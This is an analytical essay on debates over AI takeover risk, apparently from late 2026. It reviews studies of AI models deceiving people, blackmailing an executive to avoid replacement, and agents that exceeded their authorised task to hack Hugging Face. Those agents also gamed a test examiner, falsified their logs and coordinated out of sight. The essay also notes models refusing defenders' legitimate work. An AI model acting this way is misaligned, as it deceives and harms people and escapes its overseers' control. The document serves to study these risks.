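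Those who doubt that talk of extinction has drawn much lawmaking away from present harms find their best evidence in recent laws and executive orders. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued at the height of the first wave of extinction warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

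Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald, who in 2023 looked for signs that the public and funders were being distracted from present harms. Searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or increased after extinction became a common topic that spring. Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society.

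This evidence rules out a collapse in attention or money, but not a smaller loss. Interest in AI in general was growing in 2023, and work on present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Searches about copyright, unlike most of the others, may have suffered slightly. Funding is also very unequal. Loi and colleagues report that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. A group that studies biased software can keep its grants and still reasonably think the division of money is unfair.

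Influence in government is harder to measure. Loi and colleagues describe a fellowship from Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues present the fellowship as a direct channel of influence, and it is evidence of access. To show that it distracted the senators, they would also need to show that the senators neglected some present harm because of it.

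*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, compares Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that takeover fears distract individual people from present harms, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

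Both sides could cite what the European Union has done since. It adopted the ban on nudification in 2026, and the ban took effect less than three months after the September warnings, so lawmakers evidently still found time to address a present harm. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software, so people who face automated decisions will wait longer for protection. Those duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Coxon's and Amodei's September warnings cannot have caused the delay, because the amendment was already in force by July.

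Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument from distraction "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so critics may want an independent assessment. The conclusion seems fair for the public and for legislation up to 2024. The evidence on funding is too old and incomplete to support a confident answer, especially now that the warnings are much more prominent.

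### Whether companies stoke fear for their own gain

Gebru suspects that warnings of extinction are a diversion, and points out that some of the people who issue them have invested heavily in AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) separates three versions of this suspicion. Companies might be advertising, since warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is capable enough for office work. They might be drawing attention away from present harms, or seeking regulation that only a few large firms could satisfy. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks all three are clearly false.

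He argues first that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Most of them were academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

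Alexander next argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei did not work in the technology industry, but he took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race and hoped rival organisations could cooperate. His 2026 call to pace development expresses much the same idea. Finally, Alexander thinks that such plots would be remarkably stupid. Swoboda and colleagues make the related point that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their products' dangers, because alarm tends to bring regulation.

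The evidence of sincerity is good, especially for people who gave up money. The survey is less decisive than it looks, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. LeCun, whom Alexander mentions only in passing, runs an AI company and says he is not worried. A cynic could explain that by his interests too, so such explanations don't settle much.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, grants nearly all of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale,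 and that his proposals would all benefit his company.

Karpf tests this on the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The law requires banks to accept the supervisors whom Amodei takes as his model, and banks can be fined. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits in the same office, studies the same data and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. He expects the arrangement to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

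He would prefer governments to enforce the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Enforcement would help today's victims directly and would not require Anthropic's consent.

Karpf is slightly unfair to Amodei, who presents voluntary evaluators as a first step and wants governments to help bind the whole industry later. The criticism of the first step still stands, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement once it becomes expensive. Loi and colleagues add that fear of superintelligence is convenient for companies in a way that fear of bias is not, because they keep their profits unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter. This argument leaves out the important possibility that a government might believe the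 warnings and delay a profitable model. Still, a lawsuit over a biased product is a nearer and more familiar threat, so companies may well prefer to discuss superintelligence.

Alexander and Karpf disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander shows that the warnings are probably sincere, and Karpf argues that sincerity does not make a company fit to write its own rules. Alexander even supplies evidence for Karpf's side. He writes that in 2017 Amodei hired an adviser at OpenAI to plan a coalition of laboratories that would prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Alexander writes that Brockman's side usually prevailed in the disputes that followed between the two men.

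## Do present systems behave as the takeover argument requires?

People can be sincere about a danger and still misjudge it, so the motives of those who warn of a takeover do not settle how present systems behave. To gain power that people could not take back, AI systems would have to do at least five things:

1. go beyond the tasks that people gave them, in ways those people would forbid
2. deceive people who might object
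3. resist shutdown or replacement
4. act together with other agents, since a single agent can do little against many people
5. hold out once people notice and respond

Any of the first four behaviours could cause harm, but people would lose control permanently only if the systems were also capable of the fifth. Researchers have been looking for these behaviours since 2023. The evidence is now much stronger, though it is far stronger for some behaviours than for others.

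### The TaskRabbit test

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. In the popular version of the story, which Gefter criticises Harari for telling, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and found a worker to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

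By the researchers' own account, GPT-4 acted much less independently. It could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its steps on the site. A researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit. The excuse did come from GPT-4. When prompted to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot.

In the test, people supplied the plan and carried it out, and the model supplied a lie. The popular version has the machine hit an obstacle and decide to recruit a human, which makes the test look like evidence of initiative. The test is some evidence that a model will deceive a stranger when this helps with a task, but hardly any that it will go beyond the task. OpenAI reported at the time that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Later agents have worked without a researcher clicking for them, so GPT-4's reliance on people in this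 test is little evidence about what they would do.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it calls "agentic misalignment", in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with a model that shared it. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

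In an earlier run of a similar test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell the executive's wife and the board about the affair. "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential," it wrote. The researchers then ran the main version of the test 100 times with each model and counted how often the model tried blackmail.

| Developer | Share of runs in which each model tried blackmail |
|---|---|
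| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 96%; Sonnet 3.6, 87%; Sonnet 3.5, 86%; Sonnet 4, 79%; Sonnet 3.7, 65%; Opus 3, 51%; Haiku 3.5, 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 80%; GPT-4.5 Preview, 67%; GPT-4o, 15% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta, 80% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 79% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, 9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 0% |

A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%.

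In tests with no plan to replace the model and no conflict between its goal and the company's, none of the models misbehaved. Either the planned replacement or the goal conflict alone led some models to misbehave. Direct orders not to do such things often failed to prevent them, and models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead.

The resemblance to HAL is close in some respects and weak in others.

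| Point of comparison | HAL, on Clarke's account | Models in the main blackmail test |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Must report accurately but hide the mission's purpose | Must serve American interests in a company that has changed direction |
| How it learns of the threat | Reads the astronauts' lips | Reads the company's email |
| Power | Doors, pods and life support | An email account |
| Peaceful ways out | Could have asked Mission Control to lift the secrecy | The researchers closed them off |
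| Reason for acting | Protecting the mission and resolving the conflict | Protecting the assigned goal, its own operation, or both |
| Harm | Kills four people | Threatens to expose an affair |

Unlike HAL, which killed despite having alternatives, the blackmailing models had almost none. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", as Fortune (2025) reported, and that real jobs usually offer better options. The experiments therefore show what these models might do when they have few other options, but the percentages don't indicate how often an office assistant would turn to blackmail.

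The models might also have recognized that the scenario was fictional. To test this, the researchers told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was being tested. Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real, which counts against the idea that it blackmailed Kyle only because it recognized that he was fictional.

Newer models do much better. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic achieved this. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chats, so the model had learned little about how to behave when it could use tools. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.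 When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

A low blackmail rate can still be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations the model misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Developers have evidently learned to prevent the blackmail that made headlines, but not all other misconduct.

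### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test was not designed to show whether agents would misbehave. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

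The fullest outside account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. When METR writes that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, it is describing the agent's written reasoning, so Gefter's objection to reading human feelings into machines does not affect the findings.

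ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved through the specified flaw, because it is hard to tell in advance which flaws an attacker can use. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a service meant for installing software. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it, and eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

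The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks immediately. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated examiner would also check their records and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of them tried to fool this examiner.

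Some agents looked to Hugging Face, which stores many AI datasets, for clues to how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

METR and OpenAI differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the search for ready-made solutions as a primary cause. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scoring, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In either case, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to gain power over people.

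The agents did limited damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and reached some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. In total, the agents broke into four accounts on four outside services, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

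The attack ended with little resistance from the agents. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs.

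METR's evidence is weaker because its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the very long records. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was left out.

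### How the agents measured up to the list

The incident is very strong evidence that agents will go beyond their task. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, which contradicts LeCun's claim that they only did what they were asked. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but went on anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in.

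The agents also collected things that might be useful later. Of the 100 agents that METR examined, 66 expressed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This fits the prediction that agents with a difficult goal will seek resources as a means of achieving it, though it doesn't resolve Arepo's complaint that the theory is too vague.

The agents did keep some limits. One found that it could send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the plan when one of them vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told readers of the company's investigation that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it only simulated potentially destructive commands to the cloud service. A few agents refused to take part, including one that reasoned, "Clearly unethical.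 We won't."

Agents could sometimes talk another agent out of its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

The evidence of deception is more mixed. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The falsifications that METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the imaginary examiner. The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks but seldom how to avoid detection by people. There were exceptions. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics", which could easily have fooled an employee.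 The agents therefore did not fully keep the boundary against manipulating people that Pachocki credits them with keeping.

The agents responded to the prospect of shutdown in almost the opposite way to HAL. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

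Russell's argument about the coffee robot can explain this, because a robot that is going to fail anyway gains nothing by protecting its off switch. Many of the volunteers had already seen an improperly obtained flag and assumed the examiner would fail them, so they had little reason to keep running. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one wrote. Another agent, which still expected to pass, abandoned a risky experiment to avoid spoiling its own result.

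These cases suggest that the agents valued staying in operation mainly as a means to an end. They do not show whether an agent with a good chance of success would resist a person trying to switch it off, because nobody put the agents in that position. The main evidence on that is still the blackmail test, and the best-known person the model blackmailed in it was fictional.

The evidence of cooperation is much better than any earlier evidence. Agents divided up the work, created personal mailboxes and invented rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. Some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent impersonated another by mistake. One coordinator issued roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. METR thinks the agents together reached several goals that even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone.

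However, the agents acted as separate systems, overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to stop. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as permission. A few agents even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This gives some support to people who expect AI systems to restrain one another, but most of the agents instead helped agents they did not know, which had different tasks. Anyone who plans to use many AIs to guard against one would have to explain why the guards would not join in.

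The evidence is weakest for the claim that agents could hold out against a human response, partly because people were slow to respond. Agents first left notes for one another in May, and an OpenAI team noticed such activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new board.

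OpenAI's security leaders had not understood what the board was for, so they repaired the damage without dealing with its cause. This recovery was therefore not quite a victory over people who were trying to stop the agents. The agents also didn't need a plan to survive the repair, because developers can delete messages and still have a model that is inclined to write them. The agents' model had been through training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

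When people cut off access, the remaining agents showed little resistance. One received an error message, guessed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on these tests. It also says that the instructions and software around its public products can make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI made both calculations about its own systems after the event, but they suggest that available precautions would have helped a great deal, as LeCun's complaint about the badly designed sandbox implies.

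Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from hackers. The company switched to a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, and reconstructed the attack in hours. However, the agents it was investigating were not trying very hard to hide. A takeover would require agents that could keep going against determined people who knew what they were facing, and nobody has yet seen such agents.

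According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported similar cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR itself has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These incidents were less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they make it harder to blame such behavior on a single unusual model.

### Staging, role-play and science fiction

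Sceptics can object that researchers stage the worst behaviour, that the models are playing a part, or that they are copying the villains in science fiction. These objections apply fully to the blackmail experiments, in which a model discovers a secret just before its own shutdown, a scenario that resembles a film plot.

The attack on Hugging Face largely answers the first objection, because nobody planted the credentials, invented the company or arranged for the agents to meet. But the circumstances happened to resemble a staged dilemma, since the agents had orders to hack something, many had no legitimate way to succeed, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers would normally have. The incident shows that agents can behave this way outside a scripted test, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do so in ordinary work.

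The objection that a model was only role-playing is weaker when the victim is real. If an agent breaks into a company while playing a hacker, the company still has to rebuild its servers. But role-play may still explain why the model misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its training in good conduct was partly tied to the character of Claude.

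If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, then changing the writing should change their behaviour. Several groups have tested this. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained a small Claude model on invented documents that discussed whether Claude cheats to earn rewards in training but did not demonstrate cheating. Versions trained on documents saying that Claude cheats became more prone to flattery and deceptive reasoning, although further training removed the most serious effects.

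In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about well-behaved and misaligned AI. Extra text about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra text about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and the tests asked them questions about scenarios, which is much easier than working for days with real tools.

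Kutasov and colleagues used a larger model and added only positive material. They generated fictional stories in which an AI acts admirably, none specifically about blackmail, and combined them with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They think the model most likely learned its earlier expectations from science fiction.

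That is plausible, but the improvement does not prove it, because good examples might help whatever caused the bad behaviour. Hu's and Tice's experiments are stronger evidence because they also added the bad material. Together, the three studies make it likely that writing about AI is one cause of misbehaviour, but they do not show how much of that misbehaviour comes from fiction. Stories such as *2001* may therefore have contributed to some of the behaviour that people now compare with them.

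The attack does not refute this objection. Agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", words that would fit in science fiction, and METR did not investigate how their behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's explanation relies much less on stories. It found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. It believes the unauthorised messages resulted from training that taught agents to work together.

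The explanations call for different remedies. Better stories might correct what a model learns about how an AI behaves, but they will not be enough if training keeps rewarding agents that cheat. OpenAI now says it is training agents to recognise when a task is broken and then ask for clarification or stop.

The hacking assignment cannot be the whole explanation either. On 8 May, two months before the attack, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on online documents, but the agent had no internet access. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but after reasoning for a long time it tried to break into the software service to get online. It failed, but left behind a file. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database used the same service to leave the first known message asking other agents for help.

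## How soon, and how suddenly, could control be lost?

The agents that had attacked Hugging Face put up little resistance when people cut them off. More capable agents might resist for longer, so the danger depends partly on how quickly AI improves and how much warning people get.

People arguing about loss of control tend to merge three questions: when very capable AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and whether people would lose control in one event or gradually. Answering one does not settle the others. Very capable AI might arrive as late as 2060 and seize power within a week, or it might arrive in 2028 and improve quickly while people slowly handed over their decisions during the next 30 years. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could hijack the internet within 6 to 12 months is about the timing of one sudden event, so a slower loss of control would be no less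 likely if the forecast proved wrong.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from 2024, whose participants had all published at top AI conferences or in top AI journals.

More than half of the participants gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that the survey described as either extinction or a "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to Alexander, 72% thought safety research needed a higher priority. The extinction question also covers disempowerment and does not mention speed, so a researcher who expected people to lose their influence over a century could give the same answer as one who expected a massacre. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says she has tried four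 wordings of the question and received similar answers, although the share of participants in 2023 who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%.

Forecasts of dates depend much more on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of the survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those invited. Some of them estimated when it would be feasible for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help, regardless of how quickly anyone would adopt them. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

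Other participants estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two answers seems to come mainly from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation". Quoting only one of these dates makes the researchers sound far more certain than they are.

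Some of the 2023 participants also assessed the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of them gave it at least roughly even odds of being broadly right.

The forecasts are also unstable. The 50% date for every task was 2060 in the 2022 round and moved 13 years closer within a year. Both later rounds took place before AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the same researchers might well give earlier dates today. These forecasts are therefore a poor basis for a plan that works only if AI arrives in a particular decade.

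How quickly control could be lost depends more on when AI can do AI research than on when it can do everything. That date could come much sooner, because AI research requires no physical work. Forecasts of it have varied considerably even within 2026. A simple model by Thomas Kwa from February, included in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. In November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) quoted Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal figures, which gave nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

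### A simple model of recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Others use the term whenever AI's abilities help to improve AI, as two METR researchers explain in a 2026 note. This weaker form already exists, since AI writes much of the code used to build new models. Good's explosion would also require each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

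A small model shows when this would happen. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that it works twice as fast whenever its capability doubles. Let *r* be the number of times capability doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. To double its capability once more, AI must multiply that total by 2^(1/*r*), so the new work required also grows by 2^(1/*r*) from one doubling to the next. But AI now works twice as fast, so each doubling takes

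2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

The table applies this to a first doubling of 12 months. The numbers are illustrative and do not forecast anything.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
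| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

When *r* is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That cannot happen, so the model must stop describing reality at some point, perhaps because the chips run out or the algorithms can't be improved further. When *r* is 0.5, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, because new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Full automation of AI research would therefore not be enough for an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the same threshold, with an explosion when *r* is above 1 and a "fizzle" below it.

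### Computing power and experiments

The model leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *r* is 2 but that research depends equally on researchers and on experiments. If AI works twice as fast while the supply of chips stays the same, research speeds up only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The work needed for each doubling grows by the same factor, so every doubling takes 12 months, as if *r* had fallen from 2 to 1. If researchers could make no progress without more experiments, extra AI researchers would soon be useless.

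Nobody knows how severe this bottleneck is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, a laboratory could largely replace computing power with more researchers, so an intelligence explosion would be possible with a fixed supply of chips. Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. Under that assumption, researchers could not largely replace computing power, and an explosion without more chips would be very difficult.

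Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the whole feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, starting with the return on research. Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers can do with the same computing power, while the staff and experimental computing power used to develop them have also roughly tripled. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates, ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

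Next they needed to know how much better AI speeds up research, because people still do a good part of it. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, which works out at roughly 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then

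1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

This number has the same threshold as *r*, so on these estimates AI progress could not yet keep accelerating through AI's work alone. It can still accelerate for now because companies keep adding people and chips.

Each part of the estimate could easily be wrong. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the 9% has been rising. They also assumed that running AI researchers still took up a small part of the computing budget, but OpenAI said in July that this share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. In the other direction, Davidson points out that some algorithms work much better in larger models, so estimates of the return on research include gains that came from using more chips. Those gains would be missing if the number of chips stayed the same. He expects the error to be small, because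 companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before their computing power has grown much.

Progress could also surge and then stop. AI might improve only the parts of the work where a computer can check the answer. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half. Even so, the two METR researchers, who helped to write the economics paper, do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

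### Signs that AI research is speeding up

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, as a possible basis for shared limits on development. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it learns to be a useful assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

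Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

AI is not necessarily improving seven times as fast, because models with similar losses can differ greatly in capability. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the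 same loss, GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149. Progress in the years before 2026 was slow only when measured by loss, so the change of pace looks larger than it was.

In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a rival explanation for the sudden drop. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit. If so, the curve shows a company catching up and should flatten again. OpenAI admits that its sample of test text was small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Measurements of more models from more companies would help to settle this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring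 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December.

METR's investigation inside Anthropic provides better evidence about what is causing the speed-up. A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The investigators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

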